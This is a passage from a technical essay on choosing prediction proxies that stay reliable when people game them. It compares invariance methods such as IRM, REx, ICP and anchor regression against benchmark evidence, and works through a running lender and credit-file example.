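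This method uses the same directions of change as REx, so it can't introduce a new one either. Squaring each example's gradient also penalises some good predictors. In the two-region example from the discussion of ICP, the causal formula $X_1$ has an IRMv1 penalty of zero in both regions. Its new penalty is 1 in the first region and 4 in the second, only because repayment is noisy and incomes are more spread out in the second region.

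**Adversarial data generation.** An algorithm can also search for harmful changes. Cao and Chen describe CrossGrad, which trains a classifier to recognise which environment an image comes from, then alters images in the direction that confuses the classifier most. This can produce more detailed changes than adjusting the colour channels. But the classifier learns only from differences between the training environments, so it can't usefully guide changes to a feature that is the same in all of them. In Cao and Chen's tests, CrossGrad was less accurate than ERM on the four styles (81.7% against 82.8%) and slightly more accurate on household objects (64.1% against 63.5%).

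With counterfactual edits, the designer instead decides which feature should not matter, changes it, and keeps the label. A lender could add random amounts to the recorded credit files and leave the repayment outcomes unchanged. For a model that scores written answers, the edit might make an answer longer without adding information. Unlike the other methods, this can create a change that never occurred in the data, because the designer uses their own knowledge to choose the direction of the change.

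In the running example, adding noise of variance 10 to $X_2$ reduces its weight from 0.5 to 0.08. The error on honest applicants rises from 0.5 to 0.85, but if everyone inflates their file by 2, the error is 0.88, compared with 1.5 without the added noise. The lender doesn't need to generate the noisy data because, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues note, independent random errors in a variable have the same effect on a linear formula as a penalty on the variable's squared weight.

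The edits can do harm if the designer has misjudged the graph. Adding the same noise to income $X_1$ while keeping the outcomes fixed lowers the weight on income to 0.03 and raises the weight on the credit file to 0.66, so padding the file shifts the prediction more than before. If padding the file would also change a downstream record, the designer has to edit that record too, or the model will learn to rely on it.

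### Variables that never varied

Apart from counterfactual edits, all of these methods amplify differences that are already in the data. In anchor regression, the weight on the credit file is $1/(2+\gamma V)$, so if the file never shifted between regions, $V$ is zero and the weight is 0.5 for every value of $\gamma$. REx fails when only incomes differ between regions, as the invariance tests did. The formula $(X_1+X_2)/2$ has equal errors in both regions, so REx does not penalize it, however large the penalty weight. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) explains geometrically that the shifts anchor regression covers lie in the same directions as the anchors' own effect.

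Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out how much robustness is possible when future shifts include new directions. In a linear model, the lowest achievable worst-case error levels off as shifts grow in the observed directions, but in new directions it grows in proportion to the square of the shift, whatever method the designer uses. For large shifts, the best formula gives no weight to the new directions. Its error still grows because a variable that never varied might be a cause of the target, and the designer cannot know how much the target will move with it. The errors of ordinary and anchor regression generally grow faster. If all the shifts are in new directions, anchor regression does no better than ordinary regression.

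Kostin and colleagues also tested this on gene-expression data. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from three others, using normal cells and cells in which biologists had switched off one of the three. Anchor regression and DRIG did best when the test cells had the same gene switched off, but lost their advantage once the test included cells with a different gene switched off. A formula designed for new directions predicted better in that case. However, its designer has to specify which new directions are possible. The lender would have to know, before any padding appears in the data, that applicants can pad their credit files.

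## What benchmark tests show, and how natural shifts differ from manipulation

Researchers usually test these methods on an environment held out of training. For example, they train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then measure accuracy on sketches. This is a *natural shift*, a change in distribution that is not a response to the proxy. In large comparisons of this kind, invariance-based methods have mostly done no better than ordinary training. A proxy designer needs to know whether that result also holds under manipulation.

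### Image benchmarks from DomainBed to 2026

The best-known comparison uses DomainBed, a testbed from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They tested ERM, IRM and twelve other methods on seven image collections, gave each method the same networks and the same amount of tuning, and trained 58,000 models. No method beat carefully tuned ERM by more than one percentage point on average. Many of the methods can match ERM because some settings, such as a penalty weight of zero, turn them into ERM. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent testing.

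How researchers choose the settings can matter more than the method. In the first version of the study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine methods under three ways of choosing them. On the coloured digits, the average accuracies were:

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Spare examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
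| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a clear advantage only in the last row. Colour predicts better than shape in training, even though it reverses in the test environment, so choosing settings by training accuracy favours colour. A designer who chooses a proxy using records from before anyone had a reason to game it faces the same problem.

More recent comparisons give broadly similar results. On four image collections, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies of 59.8% for ERM and 52.2% for IRM. The best method with the same network reached 61.9%, but so did ERM with a different network. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, found ERM, IRM and V-REx within a percentage point of each other on each of three collections.

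Behnam and Wang's method, which chooses among three kinds of invariance during training, beat the others by 2 to 4 points. However, they set its penalty weight using accuracy in the test environment. The advantage disappeared in a further trial on photographs, where they trained the whole network instead of only its last layers. They also found that none of the three kinds of invariance held exactly in the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, whichever style they left out. This may partly explain why enforcing invariance there helps so little.

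### Sixteen tasks with named variables

It is hard to say which pixels in a photograph are causes of anything. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, therefore used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks with named variables, from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and sorted the variables into overlapping groups:

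- *Causal* variables almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- *Arguably causal* variables include all the causal ones, those that affect the target but may also respond to it, and those that plausibly affect it.
- *Anti-causal* variables are effects. The target almost certainly affects them, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

One task is to predict whether someone has a diagnosis of diabetes, and its environments are racial groups. Education, past smoking, sex and marital status count as causal. Obesity, diet and exercise count as only arguably causal, because people often change how they live after learning that they have diabetes. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease are anti-causal. Having health insurance is also anti-causal, since the cost of treatment gives people a reason to get it. The causal lists are often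 short, with 4 of 25 variables for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for deaths in hospital.

Nastl and Hardt trained a range of standard models on each group of variables and on the full set. Allowing for sampling error, the models trained on all the variables were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the training environments and in new ones. Models trained on the arguably causal variables also did better than those trained on only the causal ones in every task. In seven tasks, the models with only causal variables did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

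The causal models generally lost at least as much accuracy in a new environment as the models with all the variables did, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more. They lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the same outcome for everyone.

Five tasks included recorded effects of the target. On their own, these effects predicted the target no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they predicted it very badly in new environments. But adding them to the causes improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks. This seems to be the strongest evidence against leaving effects out of a proxy.

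Methods that learn invariance from data didn't help either. In the eight tasks with enough training environments to run IRM, REx and similar methods, none of these methods did better than a standard model trained on the arguably causal variables. Nastl and Hardt tried ICP on six tasks. It returned variables in only one, and those predicted about as well as the arguably causal ones. An older algorithm for finding causal graphs chose the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but Nastl and Hardt regard it as an effect.

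Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassifying a few variables could explain their results. They removed causal variables one at a time, added other variables one at a time to the arguably causal list, and tried 500 random sets of variables for each task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set of variables. The exception was in predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where models did better in new environments without the variable that records which skill the question tests. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, and they could not explain why leaving it out helped.

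They don't dispute the theory behind causal prediction but doubt that its assumptions hold in data like these. Causal relationships often vary between places. Smaller classes improved results in Tennessee, for instance, but did much less in California. In a structural causal model, the target's equation would differ between the two states, so even a predictor that used every cause would not be invariant.

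Nastl and Hardt also give a simple reason why using every variable works so well. Suppose environments differ only in how common each combination of values is, and the outcome is equally likely for a given combination in every environment. The best formula in one environment is then the best in all of them. The lender was in this situation when only incomes differed between its two regions.

### Were the causal variables really stable?

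In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each variable's relationship with the target changed between environments. They looked at three tasks where the causal models had fallen furthest behind, on income, public health insurance and voting. Some of the largest changes were in variables labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task. For many variables not labelled causal, the relationship changed little or not at all.

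This would be surprising if the lists contained all the target's parents and the target's equation had stayed the same. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either some labels are wrong or hidden variables also affect the target. The measurements can't distinguish between these explanations, since a true cause can look unstable when another cause is missing from the data. Because they picked the tasks with the largest gaps, the pattern may be weaker in the other thirteen.

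They also ran a small simulation with

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + N,$$

where $x$ is the causal variable, $r$ is a group of other variables, and $N$ is noise with variance 1. The number $s$ is 1 in training. If it stays at 1 in the test, a formula with all the variables predicts better. If it becomes $-1$, the formula with only $x$ does. (The equation makes $r$ look like a group of causes, so it is best read as a description of a correlation that changes.)

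The causal formula can predict better even if the relationship weakens without reversing. If $r$ is independent of $x$ and $b^\top r$ has variance $v$, the squared error is $1+(1-s)^2v$ for the formula with all the variables and $1+s^2v$ for the causal formula, which uses only $x$. These are equal at $s=1/2$, so the causal formula is better once the relationship falls below half its original strength. Most of the non-causal variables in the three tasks seem to have stayed well above half.

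This reply defends the theory, but it is not very reassuring for a designer, because Nastl and Hardt were careful and their lists of causes still don't seem to have been invariant.

### When a benchmark can reveal a dangerous variable

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks couldn't have shown an advantage for invariance. On these benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training environments usually have higher accuracy in the new one too, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. If the higher training accuracy came from correlations that do harm in the new environment, those models should do worse there.

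They derive conditions that a shift must meet to expose a model's reliance on such correlations. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states one of these conditions: in the test environment, the non-causal correlations must reverse, or their signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. The table illustrates this with the running example of the lender, giving the errors of two formulas that the lender fitted on ordinary data. $X_1$ is income and $X_2$ is the credit file.

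| Test environment | $X_1$ | $(X_1+X_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incomes more spread out | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise variance in $X_2$ rises from 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Noise variance in $X_2$ rises from 1 to 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| $X_2$ reverses, so that $X_2 := -Y+N_2$ | 1 | 3.5 |

A benchmark built from any of the first three environments would favour the formula that uses the credit file. The ranking changes only when the noise variance exceeds 3 or the file's link with repayment changes enough. A lender who saw only the first three results might conclude that the credit file was safe, although none of those environments tested it severely.

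Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noticed something similar about their own datasets. The environment changed the relationship between image and label only in the coloured digits, which is also where IRM had its clear advantage after tuning on the test environment.

Harmful correlations do occur in real data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. The tubes help the model identify patients who have already been treated, but not those who are still undiagnosed. To find more tests for such correlations, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

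The training environments also affect how demanding a test is. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) adds another training environment to the coloured digits. Accuracy in the worst environment came much closer to the typical level when colour was reversed in the added environment, but the gap remained when the added environment had the usual correlation. A benchmark that contains a reversal may therefore still be easy if the training data included a similar one.

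Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models with higher training accuracy did worse. Such a search is likely to find a few examples by chance, but some groups contained more than half the test set, and their examples shared recognisable features. Accuracy on the line across a whole benchmark is therefore weak evidence that harmful correlations are rare.

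Invariance methods can fail even a valid test. The coloured digits contain a reversal, but in Behnam and Wang's experiment ERM was right 27% of the time, V-REx 24% and IRM 21%, with large differences between runs. Their own method reached 45%, still worse than random guessing. Replacing the benchmarks would fix the test, but not the methods' problems with training and tuning described earlier.

### Why manipulation is a different kind of shift

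Nobody in Nastl and Hardt's datasets changed a variable in response to their models, because the models didn't exist when the data were collected. The target's effects were therefore safe to use. An example in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how well an effect can predict the target when nobody interferes with it. All the variables are 0 or 1, and the target has ten causes, one effect, and one correlate that becomes useless in the new environment. The first three columns give the error rates reported in the paper. The last column gives the error rates that follow from the paper's equations if everyone in the new environment sets the effect to 1.

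| Variables used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | New environment | New environment, effect set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and correlate | 1% | 4% | 49% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Effect only | 3% | 5% | 4% | 50% |

In the first three columns, the effect predicts the target far better than the causes do, because the way it arises from the target hardly changes between environments. Once people can set the effect directly, it predicts no better than guessing. A designer could not foresee this failure from the first three columns, where the effect looks like an excellent proxy.

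The same could happen in the diabetes task if a health programme paid clinics extra for every patient whom the model rated as likely to have diabetes. High blood pressure helps the model predict diabetes in a new racial group, so a benchmark would favour including it. But clinics could then earn more by diagnosing high blood pressure more readily, even if the number of their patients with diabetes stayed the same.

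An optimiser targets variables that have a lot of weight in a formula and take little effort to change, because changing them brings the largest reward. There is no particular reason to expect a natural shift to affect the variables with the most weight. A good benchmark result for an effect can even make manipulation worse, because it leads the designer to give that effect more weight.

Manipulation can also produce the kind of change that Salaudeen and colleagues find missing from most benchmarks. Suppose applicants who are less able to repay pad their credit files more, adding $c$ units for each unit their ability to repay falls below some standard. Once the lender corrects for the average amount of padding, the file behaves like $X_2 := (1-c)Y+N_2$. The formula $(X_1+X_2)/2$ becomes less accurate than income alone when $c$ exceeds about 0.62. At $c=1$, padding makes up each applicant's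 whole shortfall, and the file carries no information about who will repay. If $c$ exceeds 1, applicants pad by more than their shortfall, and the file becomes negatively correlated with ability to repay.

Benchmarks also test every model on the same data, whereas people who respond to a proxy create an environment that depends on its formula, as the simulated optimiser did in Kühne and colleagues' light tunnel.

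These studies are still useful to a designer because they show that experts' lists of causes are often incomplete or wrong. This matters just as much under manipulation, as in the case of the nail factories. The studies also show that when nobody is gaming the proxy, a model that uses only the supposed causes can perform much worse. In seven of the 16 tasks, it lost almost all its ability to tell people apart.

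That is a good reason not to discard every effect. The stable blanket keeps the effects that nobody can manipulate, directly or through other variables. Nastl and Hardt didn't test such a set, because they grouped variables only by their causal relationship with the target.

### A test that would bear on manipulation

A useful test would give people a reason to raise the proxy and then measure the target separately. A lender could divide new applicants at random into four groups. In each of the first three, it would base decisions on a different formula and let applicants try that formula out beforehand. One formula would use every variable, another would use only the causes on an expert list, and the third would use those causes and the effects that applicants can't change. In the fourth group, the lender would calculate all three scores without using or announcing them. It would have to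 fix every formula and setting in advance, using only old records.

The fourth group lets the lender separate manipulation from natural shifts. If a recession makes all three formulas less accurate, it will do so in that group too, and the lender can subtract the change. The lender would also need to approve a random share of applicants in every group, whatever their score. Otherwise it would observe repayment only among people the formula had approved, and couldn't measure the formula's errors among the rest.

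A lender that checks only accuracy might miss the gaming. Suppose applicants respond to the formula $(X_1+X_2)/2$ by raising their income by 1 and padding their credit file by 0.5. The squared error rises only from 0.5 to about 0.56, which the lender could easily overlook. But the average score rises by 1.25 while the average ability to repay rises by 1. The lender should compare the rise in each score with the rise in the target, and record which variables applicants changed.

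If the test was hard enough, then compared with the fourth group, the formula with every variable should become less accurate, or its score should rise by more than repayment does. If neither happens, applicants may have had too little to gain or too little time to respond, and a good result for the other formulas would be weak evidence that they resist manipulation. Repeating the test with larger loans would show whether the formulas' ranking depends on how much applicants stand to gain.

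Historical records would be a cheaper source of evidence. If some lenders began to reward a variable on a known date and others did not, a researcher could compare how the variable's relationship with repayment changed in the two groups. Nastl and Hardt say that people who favour causal methods should produce real datasets in which those methods succeed, and it would be reasonable to look for them in records like these. The records would be most informative about the formula in use at the time, because applicants had no reason to respond to any other.

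## How an adaptive optimiser leaves the tested range of environments

Trials and historical records give a designer more environments to test in, but a new formula can still lead people to create one that isn't among them. This objection to invariance criteria has three premises:

1. The designer can test for invariance only in the environments on record, and there are finitely many of these.
2. If the proxy is to resist manipulation, its relationship with the target has to hold in every environment the optimiser can produce.
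3. Which environment the optimiser produces depends on the proxy, so the designer can't record it before choosing.

If all three are true, a proxy can pass every test and still fail once people respond to it.

More data from the same environments won't solve this. Kühne and colleagues give an example with a yes-or-no target, one cause and one effect. The cause predicts the target correctly 75% of the time in every environment. The effect does so 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in three training environments. A designer who looks only at the effect does best in all three by predicting whatever it indicates. This rule satisfies the condition behind IRM if the designer measures error by the share of wrong answers. It is also more accurate than the cause on average, though not in the third environment. In a later environment, it is right only 20% of the time.

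The third premise separates manipulation from natural shifts. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) contrasts passive shifts with active ones, which the deployed model causes.

### A worked example

In the running example, income $X_1$ causes the ability to repay $Y$, which in turn affects the credit file $X_2$. Suppose the optimiser raises income by $a_1$ and pads the file by $a_2$, at a cost of

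$$\tfrac12 a_1^2 + \tfrac12(0.1)\,a_2^2.$$

Padding the file costs a tenth as much as raising income by the same amount. The lender has records from one region where nobody pads and another where everybody pads by one unit. The optimiser raises each variable until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to the score.

Under the formula $(X_1+X_2)/2$, a unit of extra income adds one unit to the score, half directly and half through the file, so the optimiser chooses $a_1=1$. A unit of padding adds half a unit, so the optimiser pads until $0.1a_2=0.5$, which gives $a_2=5$. The score rises by 3.5 and the target by 1. The average overstatement is 2.5, so the squared error is $0.5+2.5^2=6.75$. Under a formula that uses only $X_1$, padding adds nothing to the score, so the optimiser chooses $a_1=1$ and $a_2=0$.

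| Formula | Error, no padding | Error, padding of 1 | Response $(a_1, a_2)$ | Rise in score | Rise in target | Error after response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(X_1+X_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | (1, 5) | 3.5 | 1 | 6.75 |
| $2X_2/3$ | 0.67 | 1.11 | (0.67, 6.67) | 4.89 | 0.67 | 18.5 |

Each of the three formulas leads to a different environment. In both regions on record, the formula $(X_1+X_2)/2$ is the most accurate, so a lender who compared average or worst-case errors would choose it.

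Padding did vary a little in the data, so the lender had some warning. An invariance test with enough data would reject the pair of variables, and minimax risk extrapolation would select $X_1$ over the average if its minimum weight were below $-1$. If everyone faced the same costs, the lender could also subtract 2.5 from every score. But if half the applicants can't pad at all, the error is still 2.06 after the best constant correction.

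Knowledge from outside the data can protect the lender even without such a warning. If the lender knows that income is the only cause of repayment, and that nobody can change how income affects it, the relationship will hold in environments nobody has seen. An optimiser can get around the tests in several ways, and this knowledge does not protect against all of them.

### Moving a variable that never moved, or never moved alone

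If only incomes differed between the lender's regions, the data would contain no sign that the file could change on its own, and ICP would accept the pair. A less obvious problem arises when two variables have always moved together. Suppose an examiner's leniency $\delta$ affects both a pupil's mark $A$ and the mark $B$ that the same examiner gives to a reference script:

$$A := Y+\delta+N_A, \qquad B := \delta+N_B,$$

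where $Y$ is the pupil's ability and all the noise terms are standard normal. As described earlier, the score $(A-B)/3$ cancels the leniency. Kühne and colleagues show that this score passes several kinds of invariance test at once as long as only $\delta$ varies. The distribution of ability given the score stays the same, and so do the distributions of the score and of its errors.

The tests covered only changes in leniency, so they did not cover pupils copying answers, which raises $A$ without raising $B$. If every pupil gains 3 marks by copying, the score rises by 1 while ability stays the same, and the squared error rises from 0.67 to 1.67.

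The best safeguard is to change each variable that people can influence, one at a time, in an experiment before choosing the proxy. Testing sets of variables instead of combined scores also helps in this case. Any set that contains $A$ would fail, because the ability of pupils with given marks depends on how lenient their examiner was. But if leniency had never varied either, the set test could not detect this dependence.

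### Making a variable depend on new inputs

An optimiser can also change what a variable depends on. Suppose applicants start to pad their files according to income, with poorer applicants adding more and richer ones neglecting their files:

$$X_2 := Y+N_2-cX_1.$$

The average file and the average score don't change, so a lender who monitors only averages would notice nothing. But the error of $(X_1+X_2)/2$ rises to $0.5+c^2/4$, or 1.5 when $c=2$. The lender records income, so it could refit the formula to correct for income and restore the old accuracy. If padding instead depends on the ability to repay, as in the previous section, the file can lose all its information, and refitting won't recover it.

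New dependence on a hidden variable is harder still to handle. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) ask when data can identify a formula that is close to the best possible in the worst case. They require one formula that meets this standard in every causal model that fits the data. Without limits on the interventions, there may be no such formula. A simplified version of their example has income $X$ and hidden family wealth $H$:

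$$X := N_X+H/\sigma, \qquad Y := \beta X+N_Y+H/\sigma.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $H$. Only the ratio $H/\sigma$ affects the data, so the data look the same for every value of $\sigma$. (In the full example, another variable that affects only income lets the designer learn $\beta$.) Now suppose well-off families start putting their relatives on a payroll, so that $X := H$. The slope of $Y$ on $X$ becomes $\beta+1/\sigma$, which the designer can't know.

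Let $\beta=1$ and let $N_Y$ have variance 1. If $\sigma=2$, a formula with slope 1.5 has an error of 1 and the causal slope has an error of 2. If $\sigma=10$, the first formula has an error of 17, while the causal slope still has an error of 2. Christiansen and colleagues prove that every slope except the causal one can have an arbitrarily large error in this way. The causal slope therefore protects against large errors here, although it isn't always the most accurate choice.

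The designer can also limit what information people have when they act. A lender could collect the whole application before showing any score and limit how often someone can ask for a new quote, though applicants could still act on what they already know about themselves.

### Pushing values outside the observed range

A formula that uses only the target's causes avoids most of the problems that arise when a variable's relationship with the target changes, but it can still fail at values absent from the data. Kühne and colleagues note that the training data identify the right formula if it is continuous and every future value lies within the range that the training environments together cover. Christiansen and colleagues prove that continuity isn't enough outside that range. For any formula the designer picks, and any amount of excess error, some continuous relationship fits the data perfectly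 and gives that formula that much more error than the best possible one.

The proof uses the fact that two curves can agree wherever there are data and differ by any amount elsewhere. A designer can rule this out by making an assumption about the curve, for example that it continues in a straight line beyond the data. The observed part then determines the rest. Christiansen and colleagues build a method called NILE on that assumption.

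A weaker assumption is that the slope never exceeds some number $K$ in size. If the optimiser goes a distance $d$ beyond the data, two curves that agree at the edge can differ by at most $2Kd$, which happens when one rises with slope $K$ and the other falls with slope $-K$. When the optimiser's choice doesn't depend on hidden causes of the target, this limits the excess error to $4K^2d^2$. If $K = 1$, the limit is 1 for a step of half a unit and 36 for a step of three units, so the guarantee is useful only near the data.

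Keeping the prediction constant beyond the edge of the data reduces the largest possible gap to $Kd$ and removes the reward for going there. In the earlier example, where income above 2 has no effect on repayment, suppose the lender's data also stop at 2. For an applicant with an income of 5, extending the straight line gives a squared error of 10. With a constant prediction, the error stays at 1, and the applicant has no reason to raise their income above 2 for the sake of the score. But if more income would have improved repayment, the score no longer encourages it.

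Christiansen and colleagues prove a similar result for outside influences on the variables, such as the price of padding a credit file. A lender who has seen prices between \$1,000 and \$2,000 doesn't know how much people would pad at \$100. Even if the lender knows that the best formula is linear, any formula other than the causal one may do arbitrarily badly at untested prices. For this reason, anchor regression extends to curved relationships only under strong assumptions.

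### Exploiting errors in the fitted formula

An optimiser doesn't have to leave the observed range to find values where the formula is wrong. Kühne and colleagues split the error of a fitted formula $\hat f$ based on an invariant set into two parts:

$$R_e(\hat f)=R_e(f)+E_e\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big],$$

where $f$ is the formula that unlimited data would give. The second part is an average over whoever is in environment $e$, and the optimiser can change who that is.

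For example, suppose the lender's fitted curve is too high by 2 in a narrow band of incomes that contains 1% of past applicants. This adds only 0.04 to the average squared error, so a check on held-out data could easily miss it. If half of future applicants adjust their income to fall in the band, the same error adds 2. The relationship between income and repayment hasn't changed, and an invariance test with unlimited data would still accept income.

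The lender can look for such places before the applicants do, by searching for inputs that score much higher than similar inputs and then measuring the target there. It can also use a simpler curve, or require that the score never fall as income rises. More data reduces the problem only if it includes the kinds of cases the optimiser would create. Neural networks are especially vulnerable, because changes too small for a person to notice can make them misclassify an image.

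### Changing the target's equation or its measurement

All the guarantees for ICP and the stable blanket assume that nobody changes how the target arises from its causes, and Christiansen and colleagues exclude such changes too. But an optimiser may change the target's equation by raising a cause in an unusual way. Suppose the lender learned from people with steady jobs that each unit of income adds one unit to the ability to repay. An applicant raises their income by 1 through a few weeks of overtime, which adds only 0.3 to their ability to repay. The causes-only formula overstates the target by 0.7, and its error rises from 1 to 1.49. Recording steady and temporary income separately would help, but the lender would have to think of it first. A small trial, in which some applicants raise their income and the lender follows what happens, could reveal the difference.

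Tampering with the measurement of the target can be worse, because it affects the tests themselves. An applicant might take out a second loan to keep up payments on the first. This improves the credit file, and also the record that the lender uses to judge whether people can repay. Suppose both rise by $b$, so that

$$X_2 := Y+N_2+b, \qquad \text{recorded } Y := Y+b.$$

Measured against the record, the formula $X_2$ has an error of 1 for every value of $b$. The formula $X_1$ has an error of $1+b^2$, which is 10 when $b=3$. A lender who compared a region without this practice to one where it is common would conclude that the credit file was stable and income was not, when in fact income is stable and the credit file is not.

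No choice of proxy solves this problem. The lender needs a measure of the target that applicants can't influence as easily, such as a check on all the debts of a random sample of borrowers a year later. The lender should also keep anyone whose pay depends on good repayment figures from editing the record.

### A repeated game against an opponent

A designer might hope to learn from each new environment as it appears. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) study this as a repeated game in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*. In each round, the player chooses a formula and an opponent assigns weights to a fixed list of environments. The player's error for that round is the formula's average error under those weights. After $T$ rounds, the player's *regret* is their total error minus that of the best single formula in hindsight. If regret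 grows more slowly than $T$, the player's average error eventually becomes as low as that formula's.

The results depend on how the opponent may combine the tested environments. *Interpolation* allows only nonnegative weights that add up to 1. *Extrapolation* also allows negative weights down to a set minimum, as in minimax risk extrapolation.

For interpolation, the best possible regret grows in proportion to $\log T$, as long as no single formula is the best in every environment. ERM achieves this rate by choosing, in each round, the formula with the lowest average error over all previous rounds. The proof assumes that each environment's error is a bowl-shaped (strongly convex) function of the formula's parameters. No method can improve on this rate, even if it knows every environment on the list. If the opponent's choices are so unfavourable that an invariant formula is the best in hindsight,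 ERM's average error will approach that formula's error.

Extrapolation is much harder. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against an opponent who sees each formula before responding. One of their examples has a single parameter $\beta$ and two environments. With a minimum weight of $-1$, the errors are

$$f_1=\beta^2, \qquad f_2=\beta^4+\tfrac12\beta^2.$$

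If the player chooses $\beta$ between $-1$ and 1, the opponent plays $2f_1-f_2$, and the player's error is at least 0. Otherwise, the opponent plays $f_1$, and the error is at least 1. If the player mostly chose values outside that range, $\beta=0$ would have been better in hindsight. If the player mostly chose values inside it, $\beta=2$ would have been far better, because $2f_1-f_2$ is $-10$ at $\beta=2$. Either way, regret is at least $T/2$.

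If an opponent fixes the whole sequence in advance, keeping regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$, is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in general unless P equals NP. Regret must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$, and ERM with added random noise achieves this rate if it can solve the hard optimisation problem in each round. Extrapolation is therefore harder than interpolation mainly because it requires more computation. Ignoring constants, the average regret after 1,000 rounds would be about 0.007 for interpolation and 0.03 for extrapolation.

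These results have limited relevance to proxies. If errors can't be negative, no real environment could have the example's error of $-10$, so part of the difficulty comes from combinations that no optimiser could produce. The game also leaves out much of what an optimiser can do, because combining existing environments can't change a variable that was the same in all of them or give a variable a value that nobody had before. Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves conclude that such combinations may be the wrong model for extrapolation to new environments. ERM is also optimal only in how fast its regret grows, so in a single round it can still choose $(X_1+X_2)/2$ and have an error of 6.75.

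### Why an optimiser is not a worst-case opponent

The second premise of the objection may be too strong. Applicants want loans and have no interest in making the lender's predictions wrong. A proxy needs to remain reliable only in environments that someone would have reason to create. Rosenfeld and colleagues remark that distribution shift is rarely adversarial in practice, and that preparing for the worst case can be far too conservative.

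Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, measured how much this conservatism can reduce accuracy. They used a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with adversaries who could alter each image slightly. A network trained to withstand an adversary who gains from any mistake was right 45.5% of the time against that adversary. Its accuracy averaged 58.5% against adversaries who gained from only three of the nine possible wrong labels for each category, and 69.9% against those who gained from only one. With no adversary, it was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 93.1% for a network trained on unaltered images.

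Ehrenberg and colleagues propose training against a set of plausible goals instead. A seller on an online marketplace, for instance, wants a product to look more expensive, not cheaper. A smaller set of goals allows higher accuracy but protects the network less well if the opponent's real goal isn't in the set. Their experiments involve only gaming, because altering a photograph never changes the object it shows. A lender's applicants can also become more creditworthy, which makes them even less harmful.

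Costs also limit the optimiser. The table shows the worked example with different costs of padding relative to the cost of raising income. The target rises by 1 in every row.

| Relative cost of padding | Padding | Rise in score | Error of $(X_1+X_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.75 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 13.5 | 156.75 |

The average does better than income alone when the relative cost is above about 0.35. A designer who knows the costs can also adjust the weights. Suppose half the applicants can pad at a relative cost of 0.1 and the rest can't pad at all. The best weighted average with a constant correction then puts a weight of 0.22 on the credit file. Its error after people respond is 0.72, compared with 1 for income alone.

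*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) shows that a designer can estimate such costs in practice. In a field experiment in Kenya, the researchers predicted characteristics such as income from people's mobile phone use, and ran randomised experiments to estimate how costly each kind of phone behaviour was to manipulate. Decision rules that took these costs into account did substantially better than standard machine learning. Manipulation is a real problem there because digital lenders base credit scores on phone data. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people gave qualifying for a larger loan as one of their five main reasons for saving in digital accounts.

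How well the weighted formula protects the lender in the example depends on how accurately the lender estimates the cost of padding. If padding cost a fifth of what the lender believed, the formula's error would be about 3.2. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a formula designed for the worst case within a set of interventions has a worst-case error no higher than the causal formula's within that set. It can do worse than the causal formula if the real interventions fall outside the set. By contrast, where its conditions hold, the causes-only rule of Góis and colleagues remains error-free when applicants are willing to spend more than the bank planned for.

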